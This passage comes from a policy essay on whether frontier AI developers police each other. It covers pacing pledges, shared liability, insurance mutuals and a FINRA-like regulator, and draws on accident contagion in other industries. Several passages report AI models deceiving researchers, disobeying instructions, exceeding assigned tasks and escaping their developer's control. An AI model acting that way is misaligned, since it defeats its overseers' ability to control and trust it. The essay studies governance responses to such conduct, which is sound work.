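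Anthropic immediately committed to inspection by the evaluators but left limits on speed to a collective agreement. We would expect this if the race argument is right, because a company loses far less from inspection than from delay. Amodei noted that some forms of collective agreement are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a promise he could not have made about Anthropic slowing down alone.

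Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and leads the developer xAI, both backed the call, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, did not back it and dismissed the worries as "made up", according to Martindale (2026) in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*. Nvidia sells the chips that most developers use and earns more the faster they build, so it has an interest in the race continuing. Altman and Musk had less at stake in September, since endorsing a slowdown that depends on everyone else joining commits them to very little.

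The stock market made restraint harder. On June 4, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. An analysis from Fudan University notes that only days earlier the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A company preparing to go public has to persuade investors that it will grow quickly, and if it delays, a competitor may look like the better investment. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." The pressure reaches well beyond Anthropic. According to Axios, investors have tied about 40 percent of the American stock market to hopes for AI.

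### What the companies did

OpenAI made the most visible sacrifices without waiting for its rivals. By August it had paused about two weeks of the training that prepares models for release and put its largest training run on hold. Constantin reports that the company also required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes about a fifth more computing power. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what that model could do.

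The pace soon picked up again. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned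 tasks. The same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is strong evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. It gave up a better product in the middle of a race, with no promise that Anthropic or Google would do the same. But it had released three models that month, so its customers still had something new. It also had good reason to fear an accident of its own, since a model that deceives its users and oversteps its instructions could drive away customers and bring lawsuits, and the company had already been through one embarrassing break-in. The decision therefore shows that a developer will sometimes give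 up a product to prevent its own accident, but it is no evidence that a developer will do so to prevent someone else's.

Anthropic kept its promise on evaluators. In November Amodei reported that they had started work, and he proposed legislation that would require them at every frontier developer, along with risk assessments, audits and speed limits. He described several other voluntary measures as first steps towards following those rules. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. OpenAI also took up the idea of evaluators. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced pilot projects with the outside organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

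So within four months, two fierce competitors had adopted similar outside inspections. But neither was inspecting the other, and a common limit on speed was still only a proposal.

### Whether pure rivals would ask for common rules

Those who see developers as mutual hostages can reply that rivals with nothing in common would not behave as these firms do. Several of them fund joint safety work through the Frontier Model Forum and ask for rules that would bind them all. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "collective action among frontier labs", supported by governments, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities.

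Amodei's response to the Hugging Face break-in supports the same conclusion. He wrote that every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less serious incidents, whereas a pure rival would have presented the break-in as OpenAI's failure.

The requests for common rules are weaker evidence than they look, because rivals would make them too. In the race example, four entirely selfish firms would each be 160 better off under a binding limit. Sharing safety methods is better evidence, because it gives a competitor something useful for free. But firms may also share them because a reputation for openness attracts staff, as Amodei's account of recruiting suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic has to race towards more powerful AI to have this influence over its competitors,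 which encourages them to race too.

Karpf gives a less flattering explanation for the requests. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to make the whole industry adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Such rules can also keep newcomers out. Suppose that audits and resident evaluators cost any developer $50 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but half of revenue for a start-up with $100 million. Established firms could then support strict rules together to protect their sales, which is the same reason they compete.

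How far Karpf's suspicion applies depends on the rule. OpenAI's monitoring increases the computing power a training run needs by about a fifth, so the burden is roughly proportional for large and small developers. A speed limit on only the most advanced models might even help newcomers, who could catch up while the leaders waited. Audits and resident evaluators fit the suspicion better, because much of their cost is the same for a small company as for a large one.

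The companies' lobbying is mixed evidence. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. If he is right, OpenAI opposed the kind of rule that would have burdened newcomers most, perhaps because it would also have burdened OpenAI.

Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to be stricter in most areas, and says that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A firm that wanted regulation only to protect itself would ask for the opposite on both points. But large companies can afford more lawyers than small ones, so fifty sets of state rules are hardest on start-ups.

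## The case that shared exposure has to be created by law

Supporters of a third position accept that developers might gain from each other's accidents, and conclude that the law has to change this. They argue that reputation alone did not keep the nuclear utilities policing one another, and that it will do even less among firms that compete for customers. They want laws that make developers pay for their rivals' disasters, or that bar a developer from the market unless it submits to a shared inspector.

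### Why every utility belongs to INPO

A plant owner that ignores INPO has reason to fear the NRC. Trout cites Gunningham and Rees, who argue that a constant threat of stricter government regulation is crucial to sustaining the industry's self-regulation.

INPO membership is formally voluntary but effectively required. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began requiring owners to insure their own sites, because it worried that they could not afford to clean up after an accident. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the minimum as $1.06 billion per site. The only company that sells this cover is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, and it requires them to belong to INPO. A utility that left INPO would therefore lose its insurance and break the NRC's rules. NEIL also uses INPO's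 inspections when it sets premiums, so a poor inspection raises a utility's premiums as well as embarrassing it.

But Trout's account suggests that the tie to NEIL came only after the utilities had founded INPO, so fear of another accident, and of the regulation that would follow, was enough to get INPO started. The insurance rule better explains why every utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to it more than forty years later.

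### Paying for another owner's accident

Federal law also makes reactor owners pay for harm that another owner's accident does to the public. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when utilities were largely unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance.

The insurance on the site where the accident happens pays first. Each site must carry $500 million of private cover, which a pool of insurance companies called American Nuclear Insurers sells for about $1.1 million a year at a site with one reactor. If the harm exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme split the excess equally per reactor, up to about $158 million each. If that is still too little, they can owe another 5 percent, which raises the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor. In millions of dollars, the total available for one accident is therefore

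500 + 95 × 165.9 ≈ 16,300

or about $16.3 billion, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) calculates. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so the full sum would take almost seven years to collect. Beyond it they owe nothing, and Congress decides whether victims get more.

Suppose an accident caused $5 billion in damage. Private insurance would pay $500 million, and each reactor's share of the rest would be about $47 million. A company with ten reactors in other states would owe $474 million over two years for an accident it had nothing to do with.

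No owner has ever received such a bill. The largest claims in the scheme's history, from Three Mile Island, came to about $71 million, within the plant's $140 million of private cover.

Congress added the payments from other owners in 1975. Trout observes that the utilities did not create an effective policing body in response. They did so only after a major accident and after they had started paying premiums in advance. Trout infers that a payment due only after a disaster may be too remote to change how firms behave.

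Paying in advance also changes whose estimate of the danger counts. In 1975, a government-commissioned study estimated that a reactor would suffer serious core damage about once in 20,000 years of operation. A 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected such damage about once in 400 years. A later review of accidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

Suppose every such accident called for the maximum payment of $165.9 million per reactor, which greatly exaggerates the cost. With 95 reactors running, an owner would expect to pay about $0.8 million a year per reactor using the government's figure, or about $39 million using the insurers'. Owners who pay only after an accident can believe the lower figure, but those who buy insurance pay premiums based on the insurer's figure.

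Trout's inference is plausible, but the history cannot prove it. The utilities began to organise before any new premium could have come due, so the shock of the accident probably mattered more at first. Four years is also a short time for an industry to build an inspectorate. But the nuclear record shows that a law can make firms liable for each other's accidents without making them act like hostages.

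### Sending rivals the bill

A catastrophe could easily cost more than any one AI developer can pay. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimated $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and one estimate of $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to guard against harm beyond that point.

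Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot. The idea comes from the state funds that pay claims when an insurance company fails, but it closely resembles the payments that Congress added to Price-Anderson in 1975.

Such a law could turn rivals into hostages. In the earlier example where developers were rivals first, each lost 10 through contagion from a competitor's accident but picked up customers worth 20. Suppose the accident also leaves 600 of damage that the responsible firm cannot pay, and the law divides this equally among its three rivals. The net spillover on each rival changes from −10 to

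10 + 200 − 20 = 190

A safeguard that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point is now worth 1.9 to each rival. Since it costs 1.5, any one of them would gain by paying for it alone.

Friedman would leave inspection to the firms. Once they were exposed to each other's failures, they could agree on outside audits, share safety techniques or insure one another through a mutual, as many large American law firms do. He would write an antitrust exemption into the law to make clear that they may cooperate. Courts would decide who was liable, but a developer worried about a careless rival could do little more than press it to change. The scheme also depends on courts finding AI companies liable.

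Pooled liability did not make the utilities police each other before 1979, but an AI developer's liability would be harder to ignore. Its share of a disaster on the scale of Katrina could be tens of billions of dollars, compared with a maximum of $165.9 million for each reactor.

Friedman would set each firm's share according to how risky the firm is, and suggests estimating this from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. These measure a developer's size, so a firm that doubled its spending on safety would owe as much as before. To reward care, the formula would also need some measure of safety practices.

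Firms might also take more risks if they expected their rivals to pay. Friedman's simplest answer is that the rivals should owe nothing until the responsible firm has run out of money. But he thinks it could sometimes be better to keep that firm in business, for instance if it were close to a major safety breakthrough or if its staff and technology might end up with a less scrupulous owner. The rivals could then lend the firm the money.

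### Making developers insure each other

Trout doubts that charging developers after a catastrophe would be enough and wants them to pay in advance. His employer sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund this research. His proposed law would apply only to the few frontier developers. Each would have to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of liability insurance against specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. Insurers usually exclude these risks, but the law would forbid that.

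A developer could not meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout expects the largest firms would otherwise choose this option, and such a subsidiary would have little reason to challenge its owner.

Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit each year. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Nuclear site owners pay about 0.2 percent for their first $500 million. Trout expects few insurers, if any, to offer much more than $500 million of AI cover, so the government would have to help create a supplier. It would encourage developers to form a mutual like NEIL and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a more expensive pool if the developers refused.

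The mutual would inspect its members, perhaps with engineers on loan from the developers. It could charge a careless firm more, require particular safeguards or refuse cover. The members would also vote on its board. Trout calls this the closest feasible thing to letting competitors vote on each other's behaviour, which could help when one overconfident developer is about to make a mistake.

Trout concedes that the nuclear industry already had liability insurance when Three Mile Island melted down. The insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, belongs to insurance companies rather than the utilities, and he takes this as a sign that mutuals are better at getting an industry to cooperate. Members of a mutual keep the savings from having fewer accidents, and they know each other's business. But the utilities formed their mutual, NEIL, after the worst accident in their history, so it is hard to tell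 how much of the improvement came from who owned the insurer.

The shared financial loss would be modest in AI. If four developers owned the mutual equally and it paid out $2 billion, each would lose about $500 million. That is 0.05 percent of the value of a company worth $1 trillion, which could recover the money by winning a small part of the affected firm's business. The mutual would therefore do little by itself to turn rivals into hostages. Most of its power would come from the law, because a developer without its cover would be operating illegally.

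### A FINRA for AI

The law could give an inspector that power without involving insurance. American securities brokers, for example, must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation. This is an industry-run body that sets binding rules under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whose fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA writes rules, subject to the SEC's approval, and examines its members. It can fine brokers, suspend them or bar them from the business for good, though they can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

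On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA to test frontier AI models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that developers would submit new models up to thirty days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to go through it to release a model in the United States.

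Thomas, a law student at Harvard, had set out a more detailed version in April. Congress would require large developers to join a body that would grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, and would create an agency to supervise it. The body could suspend a model released in breach of the rules and, in extreme cases, shut down the developer. Minor changes to tests could take effect at once, and the agency would have a limited time to reverse them.

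The three proposals divide the work as follows:

| | Friedman | Trout | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The other developers, after a disaster that the responsible firm cannot cover | Every frontier developer, through premiums | The industry, which funds the body |
| Who inspects | Whoever the developers choose | The mutual | Independent technical experts |
| Who can punish | Courts award damages | The mutual can raise premiums or refuse cover | The body, once release in the United States depends on its review |

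Under Hassabis's plan, developers would obey the rules in order to keep selling in the United States. They would not be mutual hostages, because a rival's accident would harm them no more than it does now. Each could also accept strict rules more easily if its competitors had to follow them, which is Thomas's answer to the race. If this works, an industry can be well policed without shared exposure, and INPO's effectiveness may owe more to licences and insurance requirements than to fear of a common disaster.

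### The White House review

Hassabis's plan won praise from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, but the leading developers do not all want the same thing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Amodei prefers a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block model releases from its first day. Altman favours an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and countries.

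Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of that report, describes an independent regulator that would vet models with help from the industry. 杨's Chinese account of the report, *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, adds that the industry would fund the regulator, which would answer to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal. Officials had not yet decided which tests the regulator would run or what the SEC would do.

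The administration had already intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. Both companies complained that the government had gone too far, so a predictable process had some appeal for them.

The review now appears to have stalled. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials circulated a draft order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but that it went no further. In September, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) used President Trump's remarks to argue for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control. Thomas's version would need an act of Congress anyway, because it depends on compulsory membership.

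### Pricing a catastrophe

An insurer that cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one cannot reward care with a lower premium. Trout takes this objection from the legal scholars Schwarcz and Wolff, who base it on the record of insurance against cyberattacks. He accepts that the problem is serious but replies that insurers can require specific safeguards before covering a firm. They can also charge more as a developer's operations grow, which would discourage firms from deploying risky systems too widely, though it would not reward care.

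Thomas is less impressed by cyber insurers. After decades of failure, they did reduce their customers' losses, mainly by getting them to adopt long-established precautions, such as installing software updates promptly. But frontier developers need to work out new precautions for new dangers, and an insurer may not know what to ask for.

Trout finds that insurers have handled other catastrophes fairly well when they anticipated them and badly when they did not. Before September 11, 2001, insurers typically covered terrorism at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, but insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout therefore suggests that the law could require AI insurers to search systematically for new threats.

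The nuclear insurers' good estimates are only partly reassuring. The insurers had more than twenty years to study reactors before 1981, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. They also cover only the first $500 million of harm to the public, a limit that Trout notes has barely risen since 1957 after inflation. By comparison, a single commercial aircraft carries $750 million to $2 billion of insurance, according to Thomas. Nuclear insurers have shown that they can estimate the chance of an accident, but they have never had to cover the full cost of a catastrophe.

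A body like FINRA would have to decide which models are safe enough to release, though it would not need to price the risk. Nguyen and colleagues warn that there is no settled science for judging whether a model is safe enough. They recommend that the body certify a developer's processes and keep monitoring its models, because a single test soon goes out of date.

### Rules written by the largest firms

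All three proposals give frontier developers a large role in policing themselves. Axios reports that critics fear the biggest firms would shape the rules to protect their own position, since they already have the lawyers and security staff for a complicated certification process. Thomas replies that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance would hardly keep anyone out. That answer is reasonable for frontier companies, provided the rules do not gradually spread to smaller ones.

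Large firms might also use their influence to keep the rules weak. Nguyen and colleagues compare a regulator that depends on industry money to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, but the public members can have conflicts of interest too. An AI body might have only a dozen or so member firms, by Thomas's estimate, so each would have far more influence than a typical broker has in FINRA. But the supervising agency could watch a dozen firms more easily than 3,000.

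Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not fund the people who define what counts as safe. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. Developers would have to commit funding and access to their models for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

### Rescue or backlash

The threat of a large bill also deters developers less if they expect the government to pay it. Trout thinks a rescue is likely only if the disaster is large enough to need an emergency response and the government considers the industry vital. He believes the dangers experts warn about meet the first condition, and that AI is getting closer to meeting the second as politicians of both parties describe it as essential to the economy and national security.

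A government could rescue a developer without saving it from bankruptcy, by compensating victims, paying for the emergency response, or giving the developer cheap loans and new contracts. In the example of shared liability, a 50% chance that the government would cover the unpaid damage would cut each rival's expected bill from 200 to 100. The safeguard would then be worth 0.9 to each rival instead of 1.9. No rival would buy it alone for 1.5, but any two could profitably share the cost.

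Insurance can compensate some of the people harmed by an accident. After Three Mile Island, insurers advanced money to families who had fled, and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. But the Price-Anderson Act also caps what reactor owners owe, which critics call a subsidy. The Congressional Research Service notes that harm to the public from Fukushima has exceeded $90 billion. Liability for an American accident involving three reactors at one site would be limited to $47.8 billion.

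Trout points out that the expectation of a rescue is partly incompatible with the expectation of a regulatory backlash. Those who think developers are already mutual hostages mostly expect politicians to punish the whole industry after a disaster. If politicians instead consider AI too important to lose, the other developers have less to fear from an accident, and the one that caused it may survive.

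A government could do both, rescuing a company and then imposing strict rules on the whole industry, much as the United States did with its banks after 2008. But nobody can be sure in advance which response will dominate, and a developer's executives may assume the more convenient one. The developer has to pay its insurance premiums whatever they assume, which is probably a better argument for Trout's advance payments than the history of the utilities between 1975 and 1979.

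## Whether accidents spread damage in other industries

If an accident at one AI developer already hurts its rivals more than it helps them, developers don't need a law to make them each other's hostages. Economists have measured the effects of many failures and accidents in other industries on competitors, mostly through share prices.

### When a competitor goes bankrupt

Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, examined how a company's bankruptcy affects its competitors' shares. A portfolio of competitors, weighted by company size, lost 1 percent of its value on average, so contagion usually outweighed the benefit of losing a rival. But in industries with little debt and only a few large firms, competitors gained. EventStudyTools' *Competitive Dynamics*, a guide to this kind of research, puts that gain at about 2.2 percent.

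The number of firms matters because it determines how much business each survivor can gain when one closes. If one of four equal firms closes and its customers spread evenly over the other three, each survivor's sales rise by a third. With fifty firms, the rise is only about 2 percent, and a small loss of confidence in the industry could wipe that out.

Debt magnifies shareholders' losses. A company with assets of 100 and debts of 80 has 20 left for its shareholders, so a 1 percent fall in the value of its assets costs them 5 percent. With debts of 20, the same fall costs them 1.25 percent. Debt magnifies gains too, so this arithmetic cannot explain why competitors lose in some industries and gain in others. Heavily indebted firms may also find it harder to expand and take over a failed rival's customers.

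Cheng and McDonald, in *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, found a similar contrast between airlines and railroads. Surviving airlines' shares rose when a competitor went bankrupt, while surviving railroads' shares fell. They attribute the difference to market structure. An airline passenger can often book with another carrier on the same route, whereas a factory beside one company's track may have no other railroad to use.

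Bankruptcies also raise competitors' borrowing costs. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* found that companies paid higher interest margins on loans they took out or renegotiated within two years of a rival's bankruptcy. The increase was smaller in concentrated industries, which is consistent with Lang and Stulz's results.

A bankruptcy is probably better for rivals than an accident. *Effects of advertising and R&D on spillovers from a rival's bankruptcy* (2023) reports that a bankrupt company's shares fall by more than 20 percent on average, compared with 1 percent or less after a product recall or data breach. A bankrupt company has to restructure and may disappear, which leaves more business for its competitors than most accidents would. Bankruptcies also rarely prompt new safety rules. But unlike an accident, a bankruptcy can reveal that demand is weak across the industry.

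Frontier AI has only a few large firms, so on this evidence rivals would be more likely to gain than in most industries. That gain would be less likely if developers borrow heavily to build data centres.

### Recalls and data breaches

Rivals fare worse in the evidence from accidents themselves. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman in which a drug recall by one company lowered the value of 50 rivals by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost even more than the company that issued the recall. This is surprising, since drivers who lost faith in a Ford could buy a General Motors car instead.

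EventStudyTools describes similar results after criminals stole customer data from the American retailer Target in 2013. About 168 other retailers lost value, and those most like Target lost more. Recent studies of product recalls also find that competitors lose value on average. But competitors also gain from recalls, and the gain grows and can exceed the loss when the hazard is severe or the company handles the recall passively.

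The finding on severe hazards is some evidence against the view that contagion in AI will grow with the size of the accident. A severe fault gives customers a stronger reason to leave the company responsible, most obviously for its competitors. But even a severe recall rarely threatens to end a whole line of business, whereas a ban on advanced AI would.

### Bhopal

In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1995), in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*, followed Union Carbide's shares and those of other American chemical makers for the next twenty trading days. At the lowest point, Union Carbide had lost about 32 percent. Companies that used similar chemicals had lost 2.7 percent and other chemical companies 1.7 percent. By the twentieth day Union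 Carbide was still down about 26 percent, but both groups of competitors had recovered completely.

Kalra and colleagues think the shares fell partly because investors did not yet know how bad the disaster was, and recovered as the facts came out. The competitors' losses were so small that statistical tests barely distinguish them from chance. Relative to their value, the companies most similar to Union Carbide lost about a twelfth as much as it did from the deadliest industrial accident on record, and their losses lasted only a few weeks.

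*Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994) found that other chemical firms lost less market value if they had already published more about their environmental record.

Barnett and King quote a trade magazine's report from early 1985 that insurers were treating any business involving chemicals like Bhopal, even if it posed no hazard to the public. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls showing that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between one chemical company and the industry as a whole. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent.

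Chemical executives concluded, as nuclear utilities had after Three Mile Island, that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt", in the words of a Dow Chemical vice president. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Its ten principles and six codes covered matters such as plant safety, pollution and relations with neighbours. But companies set their own targets and graded their own progress, and no outside inspector checked the results.

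### Whether Responsible Care contained the damage

Barnett and King tested whether the programme changed how far losses spread. They searched newspapers for accidents at American chemical plants and refineries from 1980 to 2000 and kept 92 in which someone was hurt or killed, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. They calculated abnormal returns over the five days after each accident for 735 companies with chemical operations.

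Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share value. The loss rose to about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, then fell to almost nothing. The companies that had the accidents lost an average of 1 percent over the whole period. So in the late 1980s, a fairly ordinary accident hurt the other companies about as much, in proportion to their share value, as an accident typically hurt the company responsible.

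There is little evidence for the first part of this pattern, because only about 4 percent of the observations, or roughly four accidents, date from before Bhopal. The fall after 1989 is better supported, with about sixteen accidents in the late 1980s and more than seventy afterwards. Barnett and King also checked whether people were forgetting Bhopal, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain the fall.

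Their best evidence comes from comparing accidents at different companies. Before Responsible Care, accidents at members of the trade association did more harm to the rest of the industry than accidents at non-members. Once the programme began, this extra harm disappeared. But members gained no special protection from other companies' accidents. Each member contained the damage from its own accidents, which helped non-members just as much, so a company could get much of the benefit without joining.

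Barnett and King think the programme worked largely by keeping the public informed. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and helped members respond quickly to accidents. If they are right, an industry body can reduce the damage one company's accident does to the others without making anyone safer. Members would then have less selfish reason to police each other.

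King and Lenox had already found that members cut their pollution no faster than non-members between 1990 and 1996, and possibly more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the programme's requirements. King and Lenox contrast the association with INPO, which could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

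But pollution is a poor measure of accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by 69.3 percent, or about three a year for every 100 plants. Members' plants had more accidents than others, so the estimate depends on correcting for riskier companies being more likely to join. Matching members' plants with similar ones outside the programme instead gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. The programme probably prevented some accidents, but how many is very uncertain.

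In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), the same economists found that members' plants released 15.9 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants elsewhere. They explain the contrast in a presentation, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* Accidents raise a company's own insurance and legal costs, and managers can prevent many of them just by being more attentive. Reducing pollution often requires expensive new equipment and may save the company nothing, because the law did not restrict some of the pollutants.

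In 2005 the association began requiring independent certification, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

The chemical industry's record suggests that AI developers might police each other fairly well where an accident would cost them money, but poorly where the harm falls on other people. They could also calm the public before making their models much safer, so a fall in public concern would be weak evidence that a shared AI safety body was working.

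### Two oil spills

Executives can feel the effects of a rival's accident even when their shareholders gain. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, an Amoco executive complained that his company had been "doing fine until Exxon spilled all that oil", according to Barnett and King. Yet Patten and Nance found in 1998 that the spill had raised the share prices of other oil and gas companies. AI executives who say they fear a rival's accident may be equally sincere, but their companies could still gain from one.

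*The BP Oil Spill*, a study of the 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, found instead that oil and gas companies operating in American waters lost value. The causes of the two spills probably explain much of the difference. A ship running aground revealed little about how other companies drilled for oil, and the disruption to supply may have helped them by raising prices. A blowout at a deepwater well, however, raised doubts about the safety of others. The American government also suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf for several months, which stopped companies that had done nothing wrong.

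### Driverless cars and airliners

Driverless taxis are more like frontier AI, because they run on software trained on large amounts of data and a few companies compete for the same passengers. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her too and dragged her about twenty feet as it tried to pull over. Later that month California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

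Waymo, a competitor owned by Google's parent company, kept its permits and expanded into more cities. Share prices can't be used to measure how much Cruise's accident helped or hurt Waymo, because Waymo was a tiny part of a very large company. It had a strong product and a rich owner, so it might have grown just as fast without the accident. But the regulator did not treat the accident as a reason to stop everyone. The accusation that Cruise had been dishonest probably helped Waymo, because it made the accident look like Cruise's own problem. If Cruise had been fully open, people might have asked whether any driverless car could tell that someone was trapped underneath it.

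Aviation regulators have acted against a whole class of product after accidents. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that flight-control software, acting on readings from a faulty sensor, had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. Regulators around the world grounded the model, and in the United States it stayed grounded for twenty months. Airlines such as Southwest and American lost the use of their 737 MAX planes even though neither had crashed one, while airlines that flew other models could keep to their schedules.

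Airbus, Boeing's only large competitor, delivered more than twice as many aircraft as Boeing in 2019. But its factories already had several years of orders to fill, so it could not take all of Boeing's customers. If a government withdrew a dangerous AI model, every company with products built on it would lose access at once, much as airlines lost the use of their grounded planes, and rivals short of computing power could not serve them all.

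The attacks of September 11, 2001, had a much broader effect on aviation. Barnett and King write that people began to see any airliner as a possible weapon, and minor security lapses that had once gone unnoticed led to calls for stricter rules. Those rules raised costs for every airline and sometimes reduced demand for flying.

### What decides who loses

Contagion is stronger when outsiders cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one. *Inter-industry Contagion and the Competitive Effects of Financial Distress Announcements* (Brewer and Jackson, 2002) distinguishes contagion that affects every firm alike from contagion that follows real similarities between firms. Investors can respond to real similarities only if they have accurate and timely information, which would explain why the more open chemical companies lost less after Bhopal. The leading AI developers are well enough known that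 people could easily blame one in particular, but few outsiders can judge whether its rivals' safeguards are any better.

Whether damage spreads to other companies also depends on the apparent cause of the accident. Brewer and Jackson found that bad news about banks' commercial property loans lowered the share prices of life insurers, which held similar loans. Barnett and King cite an estimate that makers of over-the-counter medicines lost $4.06 billion in value after someone poisoned Tylenol painkillers in 1982. The poisoner could have chosen almost any brand. In AI, a break-in caused by one company's poor password security would probably harm only that company, but a model that deceived its developers and escaped their control would raise doubts about every model trained in a similar way.

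Regulators can spread the damage even when the cause is specific to one firm. Barnett and King note that the American government charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps because it could not establish which of them had contributed. California, by contrast, could suspend Cruise's permit alone because it licensed each operator separately. A government that approved AI models individually could similarly stop one developer without restricting the others. Without that power, it might have only broader measures, such as a pause on all advanced training. The kind of licensing system that some developers want could therefore reduce their exposure to each other's accidents.

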